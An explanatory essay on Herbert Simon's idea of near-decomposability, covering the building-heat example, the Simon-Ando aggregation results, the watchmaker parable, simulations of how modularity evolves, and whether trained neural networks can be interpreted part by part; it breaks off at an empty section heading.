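# Near-decomposability: Herbert Simon's argument that complex systems are built from stable, weakly connected parts

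## What did Simon mean by a nearly decomposable system?

A nearly decomposable system is one whose many parts form groups. The parts interact strongly within a group and weakly between groups, but the weak links still have some effect. An investigator can study each group by itself over short periods and treat each group as a single unit over long periods. Herbert Simon, an American social scientist who later won the Nobel prize in economics, worked out the mathematics with his student Albert Ando. Simon (1962) then presented the idea to the American Philosophical Society in *The Architecture of Complexity*, as part of a wider argument about the structure of complex systems.

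General systems theory was gaining momentum at the time. Its proponents hoped to find principles that applied to physical, biological and social systems alike, and Levin, in *The Architect of Complexity*, dates the formal start of their society to 1955. Simon was interested but doubted that such different systems would share any property worth stating. He offered hierarchy as a candidate. By a complex system he meant, roughly, one with many parts that interact in a way that is not simple, so that even someone who knows the parts and the laws of their interaction has trouble working out what the whole will do. Someone can therefore believe that the whole reduces to its parts in principle and still have to study it as a whole in practice. Wimsatt (1974), in *Complexity and Organization*, opens with this remark of Simon's. On Wimsatt's account, philosophers ten years earlier had dismissed the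 practical difficulties as a distraction from conclusions that held in principle, but by 1974 more and more people doubted that they should. Near-decomposability is a condition that reduces these practical difficulties.

Simon argues in the paper that complexity often takes the form of hierarchy. He uses a parable about two watchmakers to argue that hierarchic systems evolve far faster than other systems of similar size. He also claims that investigators can analyse the behaviour of hierarchic systems by splitting them into subsystems. Finally, he argues that such systems often have short descriptions, because they repeat a few kinds of part and because an adequate description can omit most of the possible interactions.

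### Hierarchy, span and coupling

Simon defines a hierarchy as a system of interrelated subsystems, each of which is also a hierarchy, down to some lowest level of elementary parts. The lowest level depends on the inquiry, so an astronomer may treat a whole star as elementary. A hierarchy in this sense doesn't need anyone in charge. Examples include a firm with bosses and subordinates, which Simon calls a formal hierarchy, but also a cell, a galaxy, and a book with its chapters, sections and sentences. The *span* of a system is the number of subsystems into which it directly divides. A diamond has an enormous span because the crystal divides directly into carbon atoms, and Simon calls such a hierarchy flat. Most of his theory concerns hierarchies of moderate span.

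Simon defines hierarchy by the intensity of interaction. This fits how sociologists have to identify the parts of a society, by asking who deals with whom. It also fits how biologists identify the parts of a cell by looking, because in most physical and biological systems things that interact strongly are also close together. Nerve cells and telephone wires are exceptions because they carry strong and very specific interactions over long distances.

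In a rare gas the forces between molecules are negligible, so a physicist can treat the molecules as independent and the system as *decomposable*. In a denser gas the forces begin to matter, but over some range of densities treating the molecules as independent is still a good first approximation. The theory of nearly decomposable systems gives a second approximation, which takes the weak forces into account. The investigator chooses which forces count as weak. In a biochemical system, for example, covalent bonds have energies of about 80 to 100 kilocalories per mole, hydrogen bonds about 10, and the other attractions between molecules less. If the investigator sets the threshold just below the covalent bonds, the system separates into its molecules.

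A system can meet Simon's definition of hierarchy without being nearly decomposable, because the definition requires only parts within parts, however strongly they are linked. Simon first writes that at least some kinds of hierarchic system can be approximated as nearly decomposable, but a few pages later he says in summary that hierarchies have this property. His evidence supports the weaker statement. He acknowledges that vanishingly few of all thinkable systems are nearly decomposable, but argues from examples in economics, organisations and chemistry that natural systems often are. He also allows that systems without hierarchy may partly escape our notice.

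People now use the word "modularity" for near-decomposability and two other properties, and a system can have any one of the three without the others. In a densely connected group, nodes have many links to each other and few to nodes in other groups. Weak dynamic coupling, which is Simon's property, means that a disturbance spreads quickly within its own group and slowly to others. Specialised function means that damage to a part impairs one ability while the others survive. *Severability of mesoscale components and local time scales in dynamical networks* (Yu, Delvenne and colleagues, 2020) shows that groups can be weakly coupled without being densely connected. Its example is a network built as a ring of rings. Nothing in the network is densely connected, yet a walker who moves at random along the links tends to explore one ring before leaving it, and the paper's method uses that behaviour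 to recover the rings. The method also finds the citric acid cycle in a map of metabolic reactions, which most methods based on density miss. Weakly coupled parts don't need specialised functions either, since two identical rooms in a building may exchange heat very slowly and still do the same job.

### Heat in a building

Simon illustrated near-decomposability with a building whose outside walls insulate perfectly. Good but imperfect insulation separates the rooms, and thin partitions divide each room into cubicles. At first, temperatures vary widely across the building. After several hours, the cubicles within each room are at nearly the same temperature, but the rooms may still differ greatly. After several days, the temperature is nearly the same throughout the building.

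Simon describes the equations in words. Write Tᵢ for the temperature of cubicle i and rᵢⱼ for the rate at which heat passes between cubicles i and j for each degree of difference. If all the cubicles are the same size, then

dTᵢ/dt = Σⱼ rᵢⱼ (Tⱼ − Tᵢ)

The coefficient rᵢⱼ is large when the two cubicles share a partition, small when they share a wall between rooms, and zero when they do not touch. When the cubicles are listed room by room, all the large coefficients fall into square blocks along the diagonal of the matrix, with zeros and small numbers everywhere else. Simon calls this a nearly decomposable matrix and writes ε for the upper limit on the entries outside the blocks. He proposes that in the short run each subsystem behaves approximately independently of the others, and that in the long run its behaviour depends on them only in an aggregate way.

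Two rooms of two cubicles each are enough to illustrate both. Suppose the coupling is 1 through the partition between cubicles in the same room, and 0.01 through the wall between facing cubicles in different rooms.

| | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **A1** | – | 1 | 0.01 | 0 |
| **A2** | 1 | – | 0 | 0.01 |
| **B1** | 0.01 | 0 | – | 1 |
| **B2** | 0 | 0.01 | 1 | – |

Any set of temperatures in this building is the overall average plus three patterns of difference, and each pattern fades exponentially at its own rate. The difference between the two rooms fades at a rate of 0.02. Differences inside the rooms fade at a rate of 2 if they run the same way in both rooms, and at 2.02 if they run in opposite ways. Start room A at 40 and 20 degrees and both cubicles of room B at 10:

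| Time | A1 | A2 | B1 | B2 | Gap between room averages |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40.00 | 20.00 | 10.00 | 10.00 | 20.0 |
| 1 | 31.14 | 28.46 | 10.21 | 10.18 | 19.6 |
| 3 | 29.44 | 29.39 | 10.58 | 10.58 | 18.8 |
| 100 | 21.35 | 21.35 | 18.65 | 18.65 | 2.7 |

By time 3 the cubicles in each room agree to within 0.05 degrees, while the rooms have barely begun to converge. Ignoring room B gives a temperature of 31.35 degrees for cubicle A1 at time 1, compared with the true value of 31.14. The same shortcut is useless later because it keeps room A at 30 degrees, when the room has actually cooled to 21.35 by time 100.

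The long-run behavior of room A can be found by averaging its two equations. Heat that leaves A1 through the partition enters A2, so the internal terms cancel, and the average temperature of room A changes at a rate of 0.01 times the difference between the two room averages. Doing the same for the other room reduces the four equations to two. From time 3 onwards, a thermometer in either cubicle of a room reads within 0.03 degrees of that room's average, so one thermometer per room is enough to apply the two equations. Simon and Ando call the room average an aggregate variable, one number that stands for a whole subsystem.

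The cancellation is exact here because every cubicle has the same coupling to the other room. If all the heat instead passed between A1 and B1, with a coupling of 0.02, the flow would depend on the difference between those two cubicles. They start 30 degrees apart, while the room averages are 20 degrees apart, so calculating from the averages would underestimate the initial flow by a third. Once each room has settled internally, the same calculation is off by about one per cent. The arrangement of heat inside a room therefore affects the other room, but mostly during the short time before temperatures within each room even out.

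### What Simon and Ando proved

Simon and Ando (1961), in *Aggregation of variables in dynamic systems*, showed that the building is typical of a class of systems. Their result covers linear systems, in which each variable changes by a weighted sum of the variables. The work was originally about economies. Meyer and Wessell (2010), in *Stochastic Data Clustering*, illustrate it with three small countries whose companies exchange a lot of capital at home and a little across borders. They describe the aim as predicting the economy's long-run equilibrium from short-run observations.

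We can write the matrix of the system as P = P\* + εC, where P\* contains only the diagonal blocks and C can be anything. Fisher and Ando (1962), in *Two Theorems on Ceteris Paribus in the Analysis of Dynamic Systems*, explain that for any chosen standard of accuracy short of perfection, some non-zero strength of coupling is weak enough to meet it. Yu and colleagues restate what follows from coupling that weak. Up to some time T, the blocks evolve as if they were separate, to within the chosen error. A much smaller system, with one variable per block, tracks the block totals at all times and is most useful after T. After T, one can also recover each individual variable by multiplying its block's total by a fixed proportion. In the building those proportions are equal, but they can differ in other systems. For example, one industry may settle at three times the size of its neighbour and keep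 that ratio while the whole economy drifts.

Shpak, Stadler and colleagues set out the proof in *Simon-Ando Decomposability and Fitness Landscapes*. It uses eigenvalues, which here are the rates at which the separate patterns fade. If ε were zero, each pattern would lie within a single block. As ε shrinks, the rates and patterns of the real system approach those of the separated one, so for small ε each block still has one slow pattern and a number of fast ones. The fast patterns account for nearly all the early change and hardly cross the boundaries between blocks. After they fade, one slow pattern per block remains, so one variable per block is enough.

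This guarantees that a weak enough coupling exists but doesn't specify how weak it has to be. Later researchers quantified this, mainly for Markov chains, which are systems that jump at random between states with fixed probabilities. Dayar and Stewart, in *Quasi Lumpability, Lower-Bounding Coupling Matrices, and Nearly Completely Decomposable Markov Chains*, measure the *degree of coupling* as the largest probability, across all states, of jumping out of the state's block in one step. It is 0.001 in a standard test case from the computer scientist Pierre-Jacques Courtois, which has eight states in three blocks. Courtois (1975), in *Error Analysis in Nearly-Completely Decomposable Stochastic Systems*, expressed the accuracy of the approximation as a function of the coupling, how sensitive the blocks' solutions are to small changes, and how far each block is from splitting further. According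 to *Near complete decomposability* (1997), the error is of the order of the coupling, ε, so halving the coupling roughly halves the error. Courtois also gave a procedure for estimates with an error of order ε².

Bounds that hold at every moment are looser. Michel and Siegle, in *Markov Chain Aggregation with Error Bounds on Transient Distributions*, consider any grouping of a Markov chain's states and show that each step adds at most a fixed amount, computable in advance, to the error. This bound is useful for short runs, but two probability distributions can differ by at most 2 on their measure, so if each step may add 0.001, the bound is uninformative after 2,000 steps. *Finding the Smallest Possible Exact Aggregation of a Markov Chain* (2025) uses nearly decomposable chains to show that a general bound on aggregation error cannot be improved for them.

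A small ε is not enough to make a system nearly decomposable, because the coupling must be weak relative to the speeds inside the blocks. Iwasaki and Bhandari, in *Formal Basis for Commonsense Abstraction of Dynamic Systems*, give Courtois's condition that the slowest rate of every block must be slower than all the remaining rates of all the blocks. The small building easily meets this condition, since its slow rates are 0 and 0.02 and its fast rates are 2 and 2.02. If the thin partitions insulated as well as the wall, every coupling would be 0.01, and the three patterns of difference would fade at rates of 0.02, 0.02 and 0.04. One thermometer per room would then no longer work, even though no entry outside the blocks had changed.

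Size alone can have the same effect. If each room is a row of 100 cubicles, with coupling 1 between neighbours and 0.01 through the wall, as before, every link inside a room is still a hundred times stronger than any link between rooms. But heat takes a long time to travel down a row of 100 cubicles, and the slowest internal pattern fades at a rate of about 0.001, twenty times slower than the difference between the rooms. Facing cubicles on either side of the wall reach the same temperature long before the two ends of one room do. Meyer and Wessell measure how separate two blocks are by the share of the matrix total that lies outside them, and they warn that no fixed value of this share marks a matrix as nearly uncoupled. The share is about 0.5 per cent for the long rooms and 1 per cent for the four-cubicle building, so the long rooms look better separated by this measure even though they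 behave much less like separate blocks.

Iwasaki and Bhandari handle a block that has several slow patterns by keeping several aggregate variables for it, which in a long room means several thermometers. Yu and colleagues object to the condition itself, because it compares every block with every other, and they see little reason for such uniformity to arise on its own in a large, varied network. They instead score one group of states at a time. The score, which they call severability, is the average of two numbers between 0 and 1: the probability that a random walker has not yet left the group after a given time, and how thoroughly the walker has mixed within it by then. A high score justifies using the two Simon-Ando approximations for that group alone, whatever the rest of the network is like. Groups may overlap, and some nodes may belong to none.

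### Hubs and nonlinear links

Simon noticed one exception in economics. A table of the flows of materials between industries looks nearly decomposable, since each industry deals mostly with a few others, but consumption does not fit because it has strong links to most of the economy. Simon says only that decomposability needs a slight modification to accommodate it, which understates the change needed. If the four-cubicle building gains a central shaft the size of one cubicle, with a coupling of 1 to each of the four, the difference between the rooms fades at a rate of 1.02 instead of 0.02, and the differences inside them fade at about 3. The separation of time scales falls from a hundredfold to threefold, even though the wall between the rooms is as thick as before. One can still treat the shaft as a separate subsystem and analyse the rooms with its temperature given, but the rooms are no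 longer independent in the short run.

Paul Cilliers, a philosopher of complexity at the University of Stellenbosch, raises a more general objection in his introduction to a reprint of Simon's paper. He accepts that hierarchy is essential to complex systems and thinks that later theorists would have saved themselves trouble by reading Simon. But he disagrees about the links that cut across the hierarchy, which Simon hopes matter less than the rest. Cilliers replies that the effects of these links are hard to predict in general because the links are nonlinear, and he suggests thinking of complex systems as "decomposable and non-decomposable at the same time".

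Simon's theorem is consistent with weak links mattering in a nearly decomposable system, where in the long run they determine the balance between the blocks. G. W. Stewart (1990), in *On the Sensitivity of Nearly Uncoupled Markov Chains*, found that the long-run probabilities of such chains are quite sensitive to small changes in the transition probabilities. For example, if a chain has two groups and the chance of crossing is 0.001 per step in each direction, the system spends half its time in each group. If one of the two chances rises to 0.002, the split becomes one third to two thirds. Simon's long-run proposition allows for this because it says that the blocks influence one another through aggregates, and it doesn't require that influence to be small.

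Nonlinearity is a harder problem, because it can let a weak link produce a large effect in the short run, which the first proposition rules out. Suppose room B has a cooling unit that switches on at full power when the room passes 10.5 degrees. Alone, room B would stay at 10 degrees and the unit would never start. With the wall coupling of 0.01, the room reaches 10.5 degrees at about time 2.6, and from then on it behaves very differently from an isolated room. The theorem does not apply here because a switch is not linear. Fisher and Ando acknowledge that the results strictly hold for linear relations, and they mention an extension to one important class of nonlinear systems.

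Many nonlinear systems are nearly linear close to a steady state, so the method can still work there. Yu and colleagues tested it on a standard power grid model made of three copies of a smaller network joined by a few extra lines. The generators and loads follow nonlinear equations. They identified the three regions using a linear approximation that holds for small departures from synchrony, then ran the full nonlinear model with one region collapsed into a single variable. The rest of the grid behaved much as before. When they collapsed an arbitrary piece instead, the simulation went badly wrong, so the choice of parts mattered a great deal even where the approximation was available. The runs began from phase angles that already matched within each part.

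No theorem can settle whether a given system's links are weak enough, and the answer can depend on which process one follows. Shpak and colleagues looked for near-decomposability in mathematical models of evolving populations. With point mutation alone, a wide range of models were nearly decomposable, at least trivially, once the mutation rate was low enough. With genetic recombination, which mixes the genes of two parents, near-decomposability was hard to achieve.

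## Does the watchmaker parable show that complex systems will be modular?

An investigator has to check case by case whether a system's links are weak enough, but Simon thought there was a general reason to expect complex systems to have parts within parts. He explained it with a story about two watchmakers, Hora and Tempus, who both make fine watches of about 1,000 parts and are often interrupted by phone calls with new orders. Tempus builds each watch in one go, and an unfinished watch falls apart whenever he puts it down. Hora builds stable subassemblies of ten parts, joins ten of these into a larger piece, and joins ten of the larger pieces into a watch. Hora prospers because each interruption undoes only the piece he is working on, while Tempus eventually loses his shop.

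### How much faster is Hora?

Simon supposes that each time either man adds a part, he has a probability p = 0.01 of being interrupted. Hora has to complete 111 assemblies per watch (a hundred small ones, ten larger ones and the watch itself), while Tempus completes one. Tempus loses about 100 parts' worth of work per interruption, and Hora loses about five. Tempus finishes only 44 of every million watches he starts, while Hora finishes nine in ten of his assemblies, so Tempus needs about 20,000 times as many attempts per completed assembly. Simon multiplies the three ratios (1/111, 20 and 20,000) and estimates that Tempus takes about 4,000 times as long to make a watch.

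An exact calculation gives about half that. Let Eₙ be the expected number of placements, including interrupted ones, that it takes to get n in a row without interruption. The watchmaker must first get n − 1 in a row and then make one more placement, which fails with probability p and sends him back to the start. So Eₙ = Eₙ₋₁ + 1 + pEₙ, and therefore

Eₙ = ((1 − p)⁻ⁿ − 1) / p

With p = 0.01, Tempus needs about 2.3 million placements to finish a watch. Hora needs 10.57 for each assembly and 1,174 for the whole watch, so the ratio is just under 2,000. Simon's figure is double that because he counts five placements for each of Hora's attempts, which is the typical loss when a call interrupts an attempt. But nine attempts in ten succeed, and each of those takes ten placements.

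The result depends heavily on p:

| Chance of interruption per placement | Placements by Tempus | Placements by Hora | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | 30 billion | 1,243 | 24 million |
| 0.01 | 2.3 million | 1,174 | 1,974 |
| 0.001 | 1,720 | 1,116 | 1.5 |
| 0.0002 | 1,107 | 1,111 | 1.0 |
| 0 | 1,000 | 1,110 | 0.9 |

Hora is faster than Tempus only when p is above roughly 0.0002, or one call for every five watches. He has to fit the subassemblies together as well as the parts, so even without calls he makes 1,110 placements per watch, compared with Tempus's 1,000.

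The calculation also doesn't favour Hora's particular arrangement. If he made ten blocks of 100 parts and joined them, he would need about 1,743 placements at p = 0.01, so one coarse division already gives him nearly all of the gain. If Tempus redesigned his watch so that he lost only the part in his hand when interrupted, he would need about 1,010 placements and would beat Hora without any subassemblies. The gain comes from having stable places to stop, which need not divide the watch into groups. Simon discusses one such case, nylon, which is a long chain of identical units that is stable at any length. He classifies it as a hierarchy with a span of one. This saves the claim that complex systems are hierarchic but weakens the claim, because a chain that grows one unit at a time contains no groups to study separately.

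Simon also concludes that assembly time grows only with the number of levels in the system, which is the logarithm of the number of parts. This is right if all the subassemblies at a level form at once, as molecules can in a solution, but not for Hora, who works alone. A watch with a million parts would have six levels instead of three, so by Simon's formula it would take twice as long to build. But Hora would have to complete 111,111 assemblies instead of 111, taking him a thousand times as long.

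### From watches to evolution

The parable grew out of an argument about the origin of life. In 1955 H. Jacobson used information theory to estimate how long evolution would need to produce a complex system, and the time was so long that the event looked improbable. Simon repeated the calculation with stable intermediate forms and got a much shorter time. In his version, a half-built subassembly is a set of parts that happen to be in the same small volume, and p is the chance that they drift apart before the next part arrives. This process needs no designer, because complex forms can arise at random and the stable ones remain.

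Simon warns against taking the numbers seriously. He calls his assumptions unrealistic, though he thinks they understate the advantage of hierarchy, and he expects biologists to have many more objections. He draws a qualitative lesson, that how long a complex form takes to evolve depends critically on the number and distribution of possible stable intermediate forms. These forms need only local stability, and some may last only while energy flows in from outside.

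Simon extended the idea to problem solving with the example of a safe. The lock has ten dials with 100 settings each, so a burglar who tries combinations blindly needs about 5 × 10¹⁹ attempts on average. If a fault makes each dial click at its correct setting, the burglar can set the dials one at a time and needs only about 500. Simon noted that this saving is much larger than Hora's because the burglar has to search among combinations, whereas the parts of a watch come together in the right order. He was not sure which example was the better model of evolution, but he thought the watchmakers gave a very conservative estimate of the savings and the safe might give an excessive one.

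Watson and Pollack, in *Modular Interdependency in Complex Dynamical Systems*, argue that neither the watchmaker parable nor the safe example is adequate. Both watchmakers already know how to build the watch, so the parable leaves out the search for a good design that evolution has to carry out. The safe does involve a search, but the right setting for each dial doesn't depend on the other dials, so further levels of hierarchy add nothing. Watson and Pollack imagine a larger lock with ten groups of ten dials and a louder click when a whole group is right. The louder click saves no time, because a burglar who has set each dial by its own click has already set every group.

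### From stable pieces to weak links

Even if evolution favours systems with stable subassemblies, the finished systems may not be nearly decomposable. A subassembly that is stable on its own may still interact strongly with the others once they are joined. A builder could prefabricate the two rooms of the four-cubicle building, each sturdy enough to stand alone, and then join them with partitions as thin as the ones inside. The building would have stable subassemblies, but all the couplings would be equally strong, so nobody could treat the rooms as separate systems, even for a short time.

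In living things, the parts also keep changing after they join. Callebaut (2007), in *Herbert Simon's Silent Revolution*, reports that Wimsatt, drawing on the biologist Richard Levins, doubted that one can decompose a hierarchy produced by selection into the levels at which its parts first came together. Mitochondria, for example, descend from free-living bacteria and are about as clear a case of a stable subassembly as biology offers, yet they can no longer live outside the cell. Callebaut also mentions James Griesemer's objection that the parable gives an insufficient account of the dynamics, and his suggestion that "scaffolding" helps to explain development. In ordinary building, a stone arch rests on a wooden frame until the last stone is in place, so a stable arch can come from intermediate forms that would all have collapsed by themselves.

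Simon offers an argument that could close the gap, although he uses it to explain why some hierarchies have a wide span and others a narrow one. If each element can form only a limited number of strong bonds, subsystems will grow until they have used up those bonds, and only weaker forces will be left to link them together. An oxygen atom can form two bonds, and two atoms that join use up both, so oxygen molecules barely attract each other. Electrical forces are far stronger than gravity, but positive and negative charges cancel inside small bodies, so gravity dominates between planets. People can hold only one conversation at a time and can have only a few close friends.

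Where this holds, strong links inside parts imply weak links between them. But Simon himself notes that this requires the combined piece to have less capacity for strong bonds than its elements had. If the capacity stays the same, bonding can continue indefinitely and produce a crystal or a polymer. In a diamond, for example, the bonds across any dividing line are as strong as those on either side. The argument is also weaker for links that carry information, because sending a message to one receiver need not reduce the ability to send it to others. Simon acknowledges this for mass communication, where a speaker's audience has no such limit.

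In a later argument, *Near decomposability and the speed of evolution* (Simon, 2002) proposes that all multicelled organisms are nearly decomposable because such organisms gain fitness much faster under mutation, crossover (genetic recombination) or both, and so reproduce faster than others. This argument attributes the advantage to weak coupling itself rather than to stable subassemblies, so it does not need to show that stable parts are weakly coupled.

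Callebaut explains why weak coupling might help. Natural selection acts on whole organisms, so a better liver matters only if it helps the animal survive and reproduce. A mutation that improves the liver benefits the animal if it leaves everything else alone, but if it also disturbs the heart and lungs, the harm may outweigh the improvement. Shortly before his death, Simon was excited by a 1999 simulation by Koen Frenken, Luigi Marengo and Marco Valente. They used a genetic algorithm, a program that copies, mutates and selects candidate designs, on simulated organisms whose parts affected one another's contributions to fitness. The nearly decomposable organisms soon became fitter than the others and displaced them.

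A result like this explains why nearly decomposable organisms would outcompete others once they existed, but not how they arose. It also may not hold generally. In simulations presented at ISHPSSB (2001), a conference on the history, philosophy and social studies of biology, selection on systems of many genes linked seemingly unrelated elements, with interactions that spanned the whole organism. The presenters offered this as a warning about Simon's intuition and the related idea that selection should favour more modularity wherever organisms vary in it.

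### Evolving modular networks on a computer

Adaptability helps a lineage in the long run, but selection acts in every generation. Clune, Mouret and Lipson (2013), in *The evolutionary origins of modularity*, therefore doubt that selection for adaptability is strong enough to explain the amount of modularity in nature. Researchers have looked for more direct pressures, and most of their evidence comes from simulations. These simulations rarely start from Simon's mathematics, and they usually measure modularity by how densely links cluster, not by how weakly the parts are coupled.

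The leading hypothesis, due to Nadav Kashtan and Uri Alon (2005), is that modular organisms evolve when the environment changes in a modular way. John Wentworth's *Evolution of Modularity* (2019), a post based on a chapter of Alon's textbook, describes their experiment with logic circuits. Circuits rewarded for computing one fixed function evolved into a tangle, but when Kashtan and Alon changed the goal every 20 generations and kept most of its component tasks the same, the circuits evolved modules that matched those tasks. Despite the changing goal, these circuits also reached a given level of performance much sooner than those with a fixed goal. Kashtan, Mayo and colleagues (2009) followed this with a model simple enough to solve mathematically, in *An Analytically Solvable Model for Rapid Evolution of Modular Structure*.

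Wentworth gives biological examples that fit. Bacteria in different places need to swim towards different chemicals, and they have separate components for sensing, processing and movement. Animals' food can change without changing how they need to breathe, and they have separate digestive tracts and lungs. The ribosome, which builds proteins, has needed to do much the same job throughout its evolution, and most of its pieces have no obvious function of their own. Wentworth had not seen quantitative evidence, but Clune and colleagues cite a 2007 study which found that bacteria have more modular metabolic networks when their environments change more often. They add that nobody knows how many natural environments change in modular ways, or whether they change fast enough to favour modularity.

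Clune and colleagues suggest that modularity is a by-product of selection for fewer and shorter links. This selection should occur even in an unchanging environment, because links take resources to build, maintain and send signals along. To test the idea, they evolved small neural networks that received eight pixels as input, four on the left and four on the right, and had to detect whether there was an object on both sides. In one treatment, selection depended only on correct answers. In the other, it also favoured a smaller summed squared length of the links, a quarter of the time. Each treatment had 50 runs of 25,000 generations, with populations of 1,000 networks.

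| Median result, unless stated otherwise | Performance only | Performance and connection cost |
|---|---|---|
| Modularity score Q | 0.18 | 0.42 |
| Share of correct answers | 0.98 | 1.00 |
| Runs with left and right inputs in separate modules | 0% | 56% |
| Generations to adapt from "both sides" to "either side" | 65 | 3 |
| Generations to adapt from "either side" to "both sides" | 222.5 | 12 |

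The score Q takes the best division of a network into groups and compares the number of links inside the groups with the number expected by chance. Clune and colleagues also searched for good networks across the whole range of connection cost and modularity. They found perfect networks at every level of modularity, which helps to explain why selecting for performance alone produces non-modular networks: they can perform just as well. Among the perfect networks with the lowest connection costs, those with lower costs were more modular. Making mutations ten times as likely to remove links as to add them did not have the same effect as selecting for lower connection costs, so the modularity came from that selection.

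The experiment shows that modules can arise without selection for adaptability and then make adaptation much faster. But the speed depended on the new task having the same two halves as the old one. Connection costs also raised modularity, though by less, on a task that needed all eight pixels at once and had no natural halves. A network can therefore have clusters of links that do not correspond to separate parts of its job. There is good evidence that nervous systems and blood vessels have evolved to keep their length down, but Clune and colleagues only conjecture about what the equivalent cost would be for genes.

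The evidence that changing goals produce modularity also has a weakness, because one attempt to reproduce it failed. In 2022 participants in AI Safety Camp, a research programme, began looking for "selection theorems" for modularity, meaning results that specify when selection will produce it. They tried to reproduce Kashtan and Alon's experiment with neural networks, but got non-modular networks under both fixed and changing goals, across a range of mutation rates, population sizes and selection rules. They had simplified how the program chose parents, so this was not an exact replication, but they reasoned that an effect important enough to explain modularity in biology should survive such a change. They suspected that alternating between the same two goals favours any network that can switch easily between them, whether or not it is modular. A modular network should have the advantage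 when the next goal is new, so they proposed drawing each goal at random from a large set and never repeating one.

It is also unclear whether these results extend to networks that learn by adjusting their connections rather than by evolving. In 1992 Jacobs and Jordan found that a preference for short connections made learning networks more modular, but Clune and colleagues note that Bullinaria later could not reproduce this with other learning algorithms. The AI Safety Camp group planned to test changing goals on larger networks trained by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts each connection slightly to reduce error. Biologists have suggested other causes of modularity, such as gene duplication and selection for robustness. *Modularity*, an overview on the LessWrong forum, states that no explanation is universally accepted.

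### Modules that still depend on each other

A network can pass all of these tests for modularity even when its parts strongly affect one another. Watson and Pollack illustrate this with four genes in two pairs, where the links within a pair are stronger than the links between pairs. Each gene is either high or low, and its chance of being high at the next step is the share of its incoming links that come from genes that are high now. A pair is most stable with both genes high when the other pair is high, and with both low when the other pair is low. So the weaker links determine which state is most stable. But having one gene high and the other low is never the most stable state for a pair, whatever the other pair does, so in that sense the pair is still a module.

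Watson and Pollack measure this by comparing C, the number of states a module can be in, with C′, the number of those states that are best for at least one state of the rest of the system. If C′ = 1, the module is separable, and one can find its best state without looking at the rest of the system. If C′ = C, one can't rule out any of the module's states by looking at the module alone. They call the cases in between *modular interdependency*. Each pair of genes has C = 4 and C′ = 2.

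The safe can be altered to fit, so that every dial clicks at two settings and only one of them opens the lock. The burglar then needs at most 1,000 turns to find all the clicks and at most 2¹⁰ = 1,024 combinations to try. This takes more work than the original faulty safe, but still very little compared with 5 × 10¹⁹ trials. The modules make the search far easier even though the burglar cannot settle any dial without considering the others.

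Evolution may not be able to search in this way. Watson and Pollack define a fitness function with the same kind of dependence between modules. A string of genes scores points for each group of matching genes, at every level of grouping. With four genes, 0000 and 1111 both score 12, and 0011 scores 8. Any single mutation of 0011 lowers the score to 6, so a population that has reached 0011 has to get worse before it can improve. In longer strings, more genes may have to change before the score improves, and the time that mutation and selection need to make those changes grows exponentially with the number of genes.

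This is a problem for Simon's 2002 proposal, because Watson and Pollack's gene network meets his criteria for near-decomposability. Selection acts on how the whole organism fares over its lifetime, which is long enough for weakly coupled parts to affect one another. A lineage that evolves by mutation alone gets the full benefit of modules only if the modules are close to separable, which is a stronger condition than near-decomposability.

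Crossover can help, since it can replace a whole module with a version that has already evolved in another lineage. Watson and Pollack report that the time then grows only polynomially with the number of genes, provided that the population stays diverse enough to preserve different versions of each module and that the genes of a module are arranged on the chromosome so that they tend to move together. When Watson and Pollack used ordinary selection in proportion to fitness, the population quickly converged on the best design found so far, and crossover had nothing useful left to exchange.

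## Can trained neural networks be understood part by part?

Simon thought that evolution favours hierarchic systems, which have parts within parts, but he saw another reason why they might seem so common. If there are important complex systems that are not hierarchic, he wrote, they may largely "escape our observation and our understanding", because working out their behaviour would take more memory and calculation than people can manage. He left open whether people can understand the world because it is hierarchic, or whether it only looks hierarchic because they miss the systems that are not. But he thought his argument about evolution made the world's own structure at least half of the answer.

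Researchers can read every parameter in a trained neural network (the numbers that training adjusts) and rerun any calculation exactly, but they still understand very little of how these networks work. Mechanistic interpretability tries to explain a network's behaviour by finding the internal parts and computations that produce it, so it depends on the network having parts. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) assume that a typical network has distinct parts that do different things on different inputs. Without such modularity, they write, nobody could decompose a network into separate functional units.

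Brain scientists had earlier taken a similar assumption from Simon. Schierwagen (2018), in *On Reverse Engineering in the Cognitive and Brain Sciences*, describes near-decomposability as the fundamental assumption of those fields and argues that they should abandon it. The version Schierwagen criticizes is stronger than Simon's, because it treats the links between components as negligible for what the brain can do. Interpretability researchers seldom base their arguments on Simon, so most of the parallels between their work and his theory are drawn by others.

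### Why the obvious parts fail

A neural network passes a list of numbers through a series of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by a matrix of parameters, also called weights, and usually applies a simple nonlinear function to each result. A neuron is one position in such a list. Transformers, the design behind most language models, also have attention heads, which bring information from earlier words to later ones. *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability* (Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues, 2025) treats decomposing a network into parts as the first stage of reverse engineering, before researchers describe the parts and test the descriptions. A bad decomposition undermines these later stages. *From Mechanistic to Compositional Interpretability* (Gauderis, Dooms and colleagues, 2026) points out that even correct descriptions of every part may not together explain the whole.

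Neurons, attention heads and layers are the obvious candidates for a network's parts, but they often don't match the computations the network performs. A single neuron may respond to several unrelated things. In the small language model that Bushnaq and colleagues studied, one attention head attends mostly to the preceding word, but other heads in the same layer do part of the same job. Some computations also run across several layers.

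One proposed reason why neurons fail as parts is *superposition*, in which a network represents more features than it has neurons by using each neuron for several features. A feature is a property of the input that the network uses, such as a vertical edge in an image. Suppose a network has two neurons for three features, A, B and C. It can represent them as directions 120 degrees apart, so that A produces the activity (1, 0), B produces (−0.5, 0.87) and C produces (−0.5, −0.87). When only A is present, measuring the activity along the three directions gives 1 for A and −0.5 for each of the others. Setting negative readings to zero then recovers A exactly. When A and B occur together, the readings are 0.5, 0.5 and −1, so the network detects both but at half their true strength. Superposition therefore works well for features that rarely occur together, but neither neuron corresponds to a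 single feature.

Simon's theorem is of limited use here because it concerns change over time. An input passes through each layer once, so a part has no time to settle internally before the rest of the network affects it. Many interpretability researchers instead look for parts that the network needs on different inputs. This property differs from weak coupling, because two such parts may interact strongly whenever the network needs both for the same input.

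Transformers also have a shared internal channel, the residual stream, which every layer reads from and adds to. It resembles the consumption sector that Simon treated as an exception, or the central shaft that ruined the separation between the rooms of the four-cubicle building. But the shaft has only one temperature, so everything that passes through it mixes. The residual stream in Bushnaq and colleagues' model carries 768 numbers at each position in the text, and parts that use different directions within it can avoid disturbing one another, although superposition makes this separation imperfect.

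### Coupling depends on the coordinates

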